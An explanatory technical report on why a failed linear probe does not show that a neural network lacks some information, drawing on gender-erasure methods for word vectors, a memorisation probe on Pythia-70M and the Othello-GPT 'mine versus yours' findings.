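# Can a failed probe show that a model no longer knows a fact?

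## What a probe is and why it can fail

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the internal activity of a neural network. Training the probe does not change the network. Researchers have used probes to look in language models for the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a city. When a probe does well, they conclude that the information is there. It is much less clear what they can conclude when a probe does badly. This matters in practice because developers sometimes alter a model to remove particular knowledge and then need a way to check whether they succeeded.

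Suppose a language model correctly answers that Marie Curie came from Poland, and is also right about several thousand other scientists. Its developers then alter it, and it stops giving countries of birth. A researcher trains a probe on the altered model's activations to pick each scientist's country from ten options, and the probe is right one time in ten, no better than guessing. Does the model still know where Curie came from? Accounts of knowledge differ, but provisionally, a model knows a fact if it stores the fact in a way that lets someone recover it without teaching the model that fact again.

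### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular prompt, and they last only while the network processes that prompt. Anything a model retains between conversations is in its weights, but a probe reads activations. Much of the difficulty in interpreting a failed probe comes from this difference, because a fact can be stored in the weights without appearing in the activations that the probe reads.

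Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps one running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes a single step, somewhat simplified, in this form:

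r(ℓ+1, t) = r(ℓ, t) + Attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

Here r(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The attention term brings in information from other positions, and the MLP term (multilayer perceptron, a small network within the layer) works on this position alone. The stream may be hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). GPT-3, the paper's example of a large model, has 96 layers. With a 20-token prompt, a researcher can therefore read its stream at 1,920 places, each with a different vector.

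### How researchers train and test a probe

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes the usual procedure for probing. Researchers collect examples and label each with the right answer. They run the frozen model on these examples, record its activations at a chosen layer, and train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. They score the probe on examples held out from training, because it can memorise the ones it was trained on.

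Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, probed a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, and held back a fifth of their examples. Their linear probe is

softmax(Wx)

where x is the activation vector, 512 numbers long in their model, and W is a table of weights. Multiplying the two gives one score for each possible answer, and each score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probe had to say whether a square was empty, black or white, so W held 512 × 3 = 1,536 numbers. Training adjusts W and nothing else. Their small non-linear probe puts a step in between:

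softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x))

W₂ forms a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero, and W₁ forms weighted sums of the result. The zeroing lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that no single weighted sum can pick out.

A probe's score means little without a baseline. Guessing that every Othello square is empty would be wrong about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to a network with random, untrained weights, and those probes were wrong only 27 to 29% of the time, because even a random network preserves some information about the moves it was given. A 28% error rate on a trained network would therefore be much better than guessing "empty" but would not be evidence that training had added anything. A negative result is a probe scoring no better than a stated baseline, which need not be chance. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a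 critical review of the method, also asks for an upper bound. One option is to train a separate model directly on the inputs and use its score to estimate the best achievable performance.

### Why most probes are linear

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did much to make the linear probe the default. They worked on image classifiers, whose last layer is a linear classifier. Training therefore arranges the network's information so that a linear classifier can use it at the last layer, and a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how far this process has got by then. They likened their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Linear probes are also practical because fitting one is a convex problem. Training cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so a low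 score is not due to an unlucky run. Later researchers added that a simple probe is less able to learn the task without using the network's information.

Alain and Bengio also recognized that a linear probe can miss information that is present. They printed a photograph of a lion next to a hex dump of the image, which shows the raw data as rows of letters and digits. Both contain enough information to determine whether there is a lion, but only the photograph would help a person standing in the savannah. In information theory, both have high mutual information with the answer. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, and for a yes-or-no question it is at most one bit.

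A layer that works only from the previous layer's output can hold no more information about the answer than that output did, a rule known as the data processing inequality. Linear probes nonetheless tend to do better at deeper layers of an image classifier. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that error fell from 8% to 2% when the probe read from layers with random weights. Those layers had not been trained on digits and had only put the same information, or slightly less of it, into a form that suited the probe.

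### What a negative result leaves open

The altered model's score of one in ten is compatible with three states of the model.

The fact may be gone from the weights, so that only teaching it to the model again would bring it back. This report uses "removed" only in this strict sense. The developers in the example wanted to remove the fact in this way.

The fact may also be present in the probed activations but not linearly accessible. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is lit only when the switches are in different positions. Together the switches carry the full one bit of information about whether the lamp is lit, though either alone carries none. Write 0 for a switch that is down and 1 for a switch that is up. A linear rule multiplies each switch's value by a weight, adds the results, and predicts that the lamp is lit if the sum exceeds a threshold.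 The lamp is dark when both switches are down, so the threshold cannot be below zero. It is lit when either switch alone is up, so each weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the weights exceeds it too, and the rule wrongly predicts that the lamp is lit when both switches are up. No choice of weights avoids this. With a and b as the switch values, a non-linear probe can compute ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

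*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that predict, before a model begins its answer, whether it will succeed. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, a linear probe scored 0.64 and a non-linear probe scored 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Some of the signal was in a form the linear probe could not use.

The remaining possibility is that the weights store the fact but the model does not represent it where the researcher probed. Similarly, a woman buying bread may know her childhood phone number without thinking of it. What a transformer computes depends on the prompt and varies by token position. Elhage and colleagues describe attention as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's, so a model might retrieve Curie's country only at the end of a question about it and leave no trace of it at her name. They also found hints that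 some components erase what earlier layers wrote, so a fact could be readable at one layer and missing a few layers later. This makes it plausible, though not demonstrated, that a model can store facts such as birthplaces without representing them in the probed activations. This possibility is easy to overlook. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, offers two explanations for low probe accuracy, that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. Neither fits this case well, because the fact is absent from the activations the probe read but present in the model's weights.

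### Faults in the probe

The model may also hold the fact in plain linear form while the probe fails for reasons of its own.

A probe can fail because of its labels. Some labels may be wrong, or they may be correct but categorize things differently from the way the network does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Othello model on which linear probes did rather badly when the labels were "black" and "white", and very well when they were "mine" and "yours".

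Too little training data has the same effect. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide and the researcher has 300 labelled scientists, a linear probe can usually fit all 300 through accidental patterns and then fail on new names. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail* (2026) traces the failures of probes for social bias in language models to weak signals, small samples and curved arrangements of the data that a linear readout cannot use. It recommends treating a bias audit as a problem of statistical power, which is how likely a test is to detect a real effect. An audit with low power will often find no bias even when the model has it. In the paper's tests, non-linear probes did worse than the linear one on real features with samples of the size an auditor would have.

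A researcher can also read from the wrong layer or token. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, linear probes for sentiment do best in the middle layers and get worse towards the last, so someone who probed only the end of the network would underestimate what it carries. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reduces this risk by using a separate linear probe for every layer at each of several token positions after the instruction. Probing more positions can find a fact that is represented a few tokens later, but it would not help in the case of the woman at the bakery if the prompt never called up the fact.

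Finally, the probe may be out of date. To save effort or to compare the model before and after an alteration, a researcher might fit a probe to the original model and run it unchanged on the altered one. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. If an alteration did this, each activation vector x would become Rx, where R is the rotation. The old probe, with weights W, would then compute WRx instead of Wx, and its score could drop to chance. A new probe with weights WR⁻¹ would recover the old scores exactly, because WR⁻¹Rx = Wx. Real retraining is unlikely to produce an exact rotation, but less regular changes can also make an old probe fail. A drop in an old probe's score is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the fact until someone has fitted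 a new probe.

### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

When a probe beats its baseline on held-out examples, the information can be read from those activations. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes. A failure applies only to the probes, places and prompts that the researcher tried. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states this asymmetry between success and failure as a small theorem. If a probe gives different outputs for two internal representations, the representations must differ, because a function gives only one output for each input. Identical outputs don't show whether the representations differ, since different inputs can produce the same output.

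Belinkov notes that one can regard training a probe as estimating the mutual information between activations and property. Apart from sampling error, this estimate can be too low but not too high, because no probe can, on average, predict better than the best possible predictor. The probe's performance therefore gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. With ten equally likely countries, the initial uncertainty is about 3.3 bits. If a probe can do no better than assign each country a probability of one tenth, the lower bound is zero, which adds no information because mutual information is never negative. The activations may still carry anywhere from zero to all 3.3 bits of information about the country.

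Early probing papers often went further than this. Belinkov quotes two of them. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018) wrote that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues were a little more careful, allowing that a property might be present but "not encoded in a useful way". Lee and colleagues would tie any claim about linear representation to a particular model, location, feature and dataset. By that standard, the researcher in the example may say that a linear probe could not read ten countries of birth from this model, at this layer and token, on these prompts. A more powerful probe would support a somewhat broader claim, but it might learn the task itself.

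## Word vectors with gender removed: hidden from linear classifiers only

A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that represents a single word. Researchers learn these vectors from large collections of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They make a good first case because they are simple. "Nurse" has the same vector in every sentence, so a researcher cannot choose the wrong layer, token position or prompt, and the vector has no weights behind it that could store a fact where the probe can't reach it. If a well-trained classifier cannot read gender from the vectors, either they do not carry it or they carry it in a form that the classifier cannot use.

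### Deleting the gender direction

Vectors learned from text pick up the stereotypes in that text. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) showed that vectors from a Google News collection completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured the bias of a word w as

w · (he − she)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Words with high scores lie on the "he" side, and words with low scores on the "she" side. In practice, they estimated the direction from ten pairs like "he" and "she". As a remedy, they set this component to zero for every word that does not refer to men or women by definition, so for "nurse" but not "queen". Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained new vectors with an objective that pushed gender information into the last coordinate, which a user could then drop. Both groups reported much less bias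 on this measure and no loss on standard tests of word similarity.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, objected that both methods targeted the direction that was then used to check them. They looked for gender elsewhere in the supposedly neutral words. In one test they took the 500 words originally most biased towards "he" and the 500 most biased towards "she", and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that clusters points by distance without using labels. In another they trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The classifier was a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which classifies a new word by its distance from the training words. Guessing would score 50% in both tests.

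| Vectors | Clusters matching gender, before | Clusters matching gender, after | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

For Zhao's vectors, "before" refers to ordinary vectors learned from the same text.

Gonen and Goldberg's explanation is that the projection changes how close "nurse" is to openly feminine words but hardly changes how close neutral words are to each other, so "nurse" keeps "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" as neighbours. For each word, they measured the share of male-biased words among its nearest neighbours and correlated it with the word's original bias. In Bolukbasi's vectors, the correlation was 0.741 before the projection and 0.686 after it.

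These tests used the most biased words, where the signal is strongest, and "gender" in them means the side of the he–she direction on which a word originally lay. Within those limits, gender was clearly still recoverable, even without a non-linear classifier. When k-means makes two groups, the border between them is a flat plane halfway between their centres, and a linear classifier draws the same kind of border. A linear probe newly trained on Bolukbasi's 1,000 words could therefore have reached at least 92.5%. The original check missed gender because it used one fixed direction, much as an old probe can fail on an altered model when a new one would succeed.

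### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used classifiers to find the direction instead of choosing it by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, is a form of concept erasure, which means altering representations so that nobody can predict a chosen property from them. For two classes, it works as follows.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form one vector w, scaled to length one, and it scores each word x by w · x.
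2. Delete that direction from every word: x′ = x − (w · x)w. The classifier now gives every word the same score, because w · x′ = w · x − (w · x)(w · w), and w · w = 1, so the result is zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors. If it does better than always guessing the commoner class, delete its direction too, and carry on until no linear classifier does.

Step 2 projects every word vector onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero. One round is rarely enough, because information about gender tends to be spread along many directions and each round removes only one. After n rounds, the vectors have lost at most n dimensions.

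Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on a standard set of word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased and 7,500 neutral ones, with 30% of the words held out for testing. A linear classifier separated the male-biased from the female-biased words perfectly beforehand, but its accuracy afterwards was 49.3%, about chance. Ten rounds of deleting learned directions brought linear accuracy down to 54.4%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man" and "mary" minus "john", left it at 80.7%. The k-means clusters had matched gender perfectly before the 35 rounds and did not match it at all afterwards.

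A small neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected something like this, because they designed the method to work only against linear classifiers and warned that it does not protect against others. The neighbours had not changed much either, and their correlation with original bias fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

One of their footnotes matters more for interpreting failed probes. They also tried an RBF support vector machine, which Gonen and Goldberg had used to recover gender after the earlier removal methods, and it scored at chance. If it had been their only non-linear probe, both their linear and non-linear probes would have failed, even though a very simple non-linear network could predict gender from the same vectors most of the time.

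### When the class averages match

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) showed in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that 35 rounds were more than necessary. They averaged the male-biased vectors and the female-biased vectors separately, then removed the single direction that leads from one average to the other. Against linear classifiers, this one projection worked as well as 10 to 15 rounds of nullspace projection. They trace the difference to the linear classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues used, which sets its boundary mostly by the words closest to it, so removing its direction can leave the two averages apart. Against non-linear classifiers, the single projection did only slightly better than nullspace projection. One of these classifiers still scored 81.6% after the single projection, compared with 85.0% after nullspace projection.

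Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whatever convex loss is used, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. A linear predictor has the form b + Wx, and a constant predictor gives the same output for every x. The loss, which researchers minimise to train a probe, is a number that measures how bad a prediction is given the right answer. It is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate losses. Cross-entropy and squared error, the usual choices, are both convex.

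One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, any linear predictor's average loss over the female-biased words is at least its loss at their mean vector, and the same holds for the male-biased words. If both groups have the same mean μ, the predictor outputs b + Wμ at both means. Its expected loss is then at least that of a constant predictor that always outputs b + Wμ, so it cannot beat the best constant predictor.

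Conversely, if the class means differ, a logistic probe can beat the constant prediction. A probe whose weights are all zero starts by outputting p, the share of words in the first class, for every input. The slope of its cross-entropy loss with respect to its weights is p(μ − μ₁), where μ is the mean of all the word vectors and μ₁ is the mean of the first class. This slope is not zero when the class means differ, so a small step down it lowers the loss below that of the constant prediction.

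Therefore, if a linear probe has had enough data and still cannot improve on the baseline loss, the classes have the same average activation. They may still differ in how their activations spread around that average.

LEACE, the method that Belrose and colleagues built on the theorem, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − M⁺PM(x − μ)

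M rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. P picks out the part that varies with the class, M⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. For two classes, this deletes one direction. Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early transformer, where it deleted 17 directions. Nullspace projection had deleted 360 directions on the same task after 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still do better than the baseline. On short biographies encoded by BERT, LEACE reduced linear classifiers to chance at predicting gender, and accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

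Two classes can have the same average and still be perfectly distinguishable. In the simplest example, each item is a single number x. Items of class A are at −1 half the time and at +1 the other half, and items of class B are always at 0, so both classes have a mean of zero. Suppose the classes are equally common, and label A as 1 and B as 0. Always predicting ½ gives an expected squared error of ¼. The linear predictor ½ + wx gives ¼ + w²/2, because any nonzero w reduces the error on the As at one of the two values but increases it by more on the As at the other. Training therefore sets w to zero, and the linear probe learns nothing. Yet x² is 1 for every A and 0 for every B, so x carries the full one bit of information about the class. The same is true of the staircase lamp with two switches, since the average switch position is (½, ½) whether the lamp is lit or dark.

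The theorem concerns loss, so a linear classifier can satisfy it and still get many answers right. In the example, the linear rule "call it A if x is above ½" gets every B and half the As right, for an accuracy of 75%, against 50% for guessing. A probe trained on cross-entropy or squared error would not find this rule, but a researcher who set the threshold to maximise accuracy would. This does not contradict the theorem, because accuracy counts every mistake equally, however confident the prediction, and a loss of that kind is not convex. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who counted misclassified words, noted that a few outliers can shift a class average enough to make their projection work poorly.

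*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds a similar warning about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. In the example as it stands, AUROC for x is 0.5 (chance). If the As are instead at +1 two thirds of the time and at −2 the remaining third, their mean is still zero, but AUROC rises to two thirds. So the same vectors can give a negative result on one score and a positive result on another. Ravfogel and colleagues defined success by accuracy, and Belrose and colleagues later defined it by loss, so vectors can pass the later test but fail the earlier one.

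### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can extend such a guarantee to every non-linear classifier while preserving the other information in the vectors, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors might encode the class in something like a cipher that no feasible computation could decode. Researchers had already tried erasure with particular families of non-linear functions and found that another family could still recover the information hidden from the first.

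Two methods from 2026 aim instead to make the vectors statistically independent of gender, which would prevent any classifier, linear or not, from beating the baseline. Both measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is above zero when some smooth function of the vector varies with the class. In the example above, x has zero covariance with the class but x² does not, so HSIC would be above zero. With a rich enough family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the class are independent.

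In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small networks that each rewrite the vectors slightly. Training lowers HSIC between the new vectors and the unwanted property while keeping it high between the new vectors and the old ones. If the researcher has labels for the task the vectors are used for, training also keeps HSIC high between the new vectors and those labels. To measure what was left of the property, they trained several kinds of non-linear classifier and reported the best score. On BERT vectors from three datasets, the most successful earlier method left that score between 8 and 14 percentage points above chance. Obliviator brought it close to chance on all three. The guarantee holds only if HSIC is zero for the whole population, but training can only lower an estimate made from a sample, and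 nothing ensures that it reaches zero.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a code and then reconstructs the input from it. Their decoder receives the person's gender as a separate input, so the code does not have to carry gender for the reconstruction to succeed. The training loss is

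reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(code, gender)

where λ sets how heavily dependence counts. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of gender, then the code keeps all the information in the vector apart from gender. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector, an assumption that they call idealised. It cannot hold exactly in a set of biographies where the share of women differs from job to job. A code that revealed everyone's profession would then reveal something about their gender, and a code that revealed nothing about gender could not identify every profession. Like Akbari and colleagues, they do not claim that training reaches the ideal conditions, and they rely on non-linear classifiers and a statistical test of independence to check how close it gets.

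This protection also removes other information. With gender accuracy at about 56%, roughly chance for the biographies, Simai and colleagues could still predict profession from the altered BERT vectors about 74% of the time. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 61% when it had profession labels and 56% when it did not. LEACE's was 77.3%, but LEACE hid gender only from linear classifiers. Simai and colleagues were comparing Obliviator with their own method, though the gap is large. Akbari and colleagues argue that the loss depends more on the model that produced the vectors than on any necessary link between gender and profession. They found only a mild loss on vectors from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model when profession labels were available.

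After either of these methods, a panel of non-linear classifiers scores near chance. This is much better evidence that the gender information is absent than the failure of a linear probe or a single support vector machine, though a classifier outside the panel might still do better.

### A language model that went on reciting

All of these methods alter vectors. In a language model the vectors are activations, and erasing something from them leaves the weights unchanged. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, ran a test of this kind on memorised text, mainly using Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. Given the opening words of the MIT licence, a notice attached to much free software, the model reproduces the rest almost word for word.

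For each memorised passage, they wrote a paraphrase in the same style that the model had not memorised. The licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied". They then trained a linear probe on the residual stream to distinguish memorised passages from paraphrases. Any probe can do this for a passage it was trained on just by learning its words, so they tested each of the seven pairs with a probe trained on the other six. To allow for differences in wording unrelated to memory, they also trained a comparison probe to distinguish one set of paraphrases from another, and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's. A gap of zero would mean no sign of memorisation. The largest gap, +0.643, came after the fourth layer.

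The sample is small, with seven passages, four of them legal texts. Part of the average gap also has nothing to do with memory, since the gap averaged +0.323 across the six layers of the trained model but +0.188 in a copy with random weights. The two networks differ mainly in where the gap appears. In the random network it was largest after the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, while in the trained model it peaked after the fourth and was still +0.241 after the sixth. The signal in the later layers therefore seems to come from training.

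In one of two interventions on this signal, Rupa and Andy retrained the model so that memorised passages and paraphrases would match along the probe's direction. A new probe on the last layer then misclassified every test passage. Reversing its answers would have made them all correct, so its accuracy of zero doesn't show that the signal was erased, though an auditor might record it that way. Rupa and Andy therefore suggest reporting a probe's accuracy or its error rate, whichever is larger. With so few passages, this score needs its own baseline, because an uninformative probe tested on seven would average about 0.66.

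The testing procedure may have helped to reverse the probe. Suppose retraining had made the average difference between passages and paraphrases zero over all seven pairs. If the seventh pair still showed a difference, the other six would show the opposite difference on average, and a probe trained on those six would label the seventh pair backwards. The reversal would then result from equal averages in a small sample, and reversing the probe's answers might not help with a passage from outside that sample.

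The other intervention deleted the probe's direction from the residual stream after the fourth layer while the model ran, leaving the weights unchanged. It used h′ = h − (h · w)w, the same operation as one round of nullspace projection. The gap at that layer fell from +0.643 to +0.161, and the average gap over all six layers fell from +0.323 to +0.193.

The model still recited the passages. Its log-probability for the memorised text fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token, depending on the passage, so a typical token became 5 to 11% less probable. On ordinary text the drop was 0.025 nats per token, or about 2.5%.

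A researcher who had probed only the fourth layer would have found at most a weak signal of memorisation, even though the model could still recite the licence. The probe detected a general signal of memorised text, not the words of the licence, and the model evidently did not need that signal to recite them. The later layers, whose weights were unchanged, had partly rebuilt the signal by the sixth layer from what remained in the stream.

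## Othello-GPT and a recurrent network: two reasons a linear probe fails

Linear probes can also fail on unaltered networks. Linear probes of a transformer trained on the board game Othello failed at first because the researchers' labels did not match the way the network represented the board, and new labels solved the problem. Some small recurrent networks store information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and no change of labels is known to help.

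### A transformer that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

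Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill (the four in the centre start full), and each game is a list of these tokens. The training data don't describe the board, the colours or the rules. On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that begin with one particular opening move out of the four possible, about a quarter of the total. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

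Whether a move is legal depends on which discs are where, so the network seemed likely to have computed the state of the board. Linear probes that classified each square as empty, black or white were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, only five to seven percentage points better than on a network with random weights. Two-layer probes were wrong 11.3% of the time after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh, compared with about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did "not have a simple linear form".

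They then tested whether the network used what the two-layer probe had found. For a given position, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for one disc changed to the other colour. They repeated this at each layer from the middle of the network onwards because, in an example they show, the next layer restored the old colour after a single edit. If the network used this representation, its predictions should have become the legal moves on the edited board. They counted two kinds of error against that board: illegal moves among the network's top predictions and legal moves missing from them. Errors fell from 2.68 per position without the adjustment to 0.12 with it, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could reach.

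By this stage, the linear probe's failure clearly did not mean that the board was missing from the model, but it was still unclear why a linear probe could not read it.

### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same trained network and changed only the labels. They labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Black discs are therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

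Linear probes levelled off at about 75% accuracy with the old labels, but with the new ones they reached 90.9% after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. The best non-linear probe with the old labels, though more powerful, scored slightly lower, at 98.7%.

A linear probe also makes it simple to intervene. Each label has a direction d in the residual stream, and Nanda and colleagues changed the network's board by adding a multiple of that direction to the activations x:

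x′ = x + αd

Here α sets the size of the change. Adding the "mine" direction for a square at every layer made the network predict moves as if an opponent's disc there were the player's own. The number of errors per position fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as Li and colleagues got with a more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction made the network predict moves as if the disc were gone, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The linear probe had therefore found directions that the network uses to choose its moves.

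The network's attention also fits the new labels. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the units within a layer that move information between tokens) that read only every second move, so one head collects the current player's moves and another collects the opponent's. In hindsight, the labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. A network that represents "mine" and "yours" can apply one set of rules on every turn, whereas it would need a separate version for each colour if it represented "black" and "white".

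### Why black and white defeated a linear probe

A disc's colour depends on both whether it is mine or yours and whose turn it is. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc.

| To move | Disc is | t | m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | black |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | white |
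| White | mine | −1 | +1 | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black |

A disc is black when t and m match and white when they differ. This is an exclusive-or, as with the two staircase switches and their lamp, so no linear probe can classify all four rows correctly.

If the four cases are equally common, the black rows and the white rows also have the same average, so by the equal-means theorem a linear probe cannot improve on a constant prediction of colour. The two-layer probes could combine t and m, as a non-linear probe can combine the two switches, but only if the activations also encoded whose turn it was. It is therefore unclear whether the network represents colour or the probe computed it from t and m.

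If this explanation is right, the old labels would have worked on a set of positions that all had black to move. In those positions, "black" always means "mine", so a linear probe for "mine" also works for "black". The labels would also have worked on positions that all had white to move, but with the probe's weights for the two colours swapped. The old probe failed because it had to use the same weights for both kinds of position.

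If the trouble came from colour alone, a linear probe should still have been able to tell empty squares from full ones. Its expected score can be calculated from the share of squares that are empty, but Li and colleagues give two conflicting figures for that. A footnote puts the error of always guessing "empty" at 47%, the baseline quoted earlier, which would mean that 53% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed colour by tossing a coin would then score

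53% + ½ × 47% = 76.5%

The paper's main text instead lists 52.95% among its error rates, which would mean that 47% of squares are empty. Counting discs supports the 47% figure. The board starts with four discs and gains one with every move, so it holds about 34 on average over a full game, or 53% of the 64 squares. The coin-tossing probe would then score 47% + ½ × 53% = 73.5%.

Nanda and colleagues measured 75%, which lies between these two estimates, so their linear probe did about as well as one that recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the discs. Li and colleagues' best linear probe did somewhat better, at 79.6%. If it identified every empty square, it got the colour right for roughly 57 to 62% of the discs, depending on which figure for the share of empty squares is correct.

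Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. This is easy to compute because a square stays full once someone has played there, so the network only has to collect the squares played so far.

The probe therefore scored 75% on three labels while telling empty squares from full ones almost perfectly and black from white at close to chance. If the researchers had scored these two distinctions separately, they would have seen that the probe was failing only on colour.

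### What other Othello networks showed

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) repeated the comparison on networks they trained themselves. In an eight-layer network, linear probes scored between 74.9% and 75.8% when squares were labeled black or white, and up to 99.5% when they were labeled mine or yours. Even a network with one layer and one attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it.

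When Hazineh and colleagues changed the board representation in one-layer networks, the predicted moves did not change to match. In the eight-layer network, interventions worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe was close to its highest accuracy there. A linear probe can therefore succeed on information that the network no longer uses in later layers or, in the one-layer networks, apparently never uses.

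As the game neared its end, Nanda and colleagues found more positions in which their linear probes did not recover the whole board correctly at any layer. In other late positions, the right moves appeared at an earlier layer than the right board. They suggest that the network may have a simpler way of finding legal moves once the board is nearly full, perhaps because most of the remaining empty squares are legal. But changing the board representation in late positions still changed the predicted moves, so the network still used it. A researcher who probed only the end of the game would have underestimated what the network could represent.

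Evidence from larger models is less direct. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. They fitted a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to another's, rather than training probes, and measured how closely the results matched. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

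Yuan and Søgaard interpret this as evidence that the models learned similar features of the board. But the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and models trained on that many random games still chose illegal moves 24 to 38% of the time. Two models can also have similar activations when neither represents the whole board. The best evidence for the "mine and yours" labels still comes from the small transformers.

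In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens to the board representation afterwards. They tried to predict individual neurons' activity with short decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions. The questions could cover whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which square the last player had taken, and which discs had just flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

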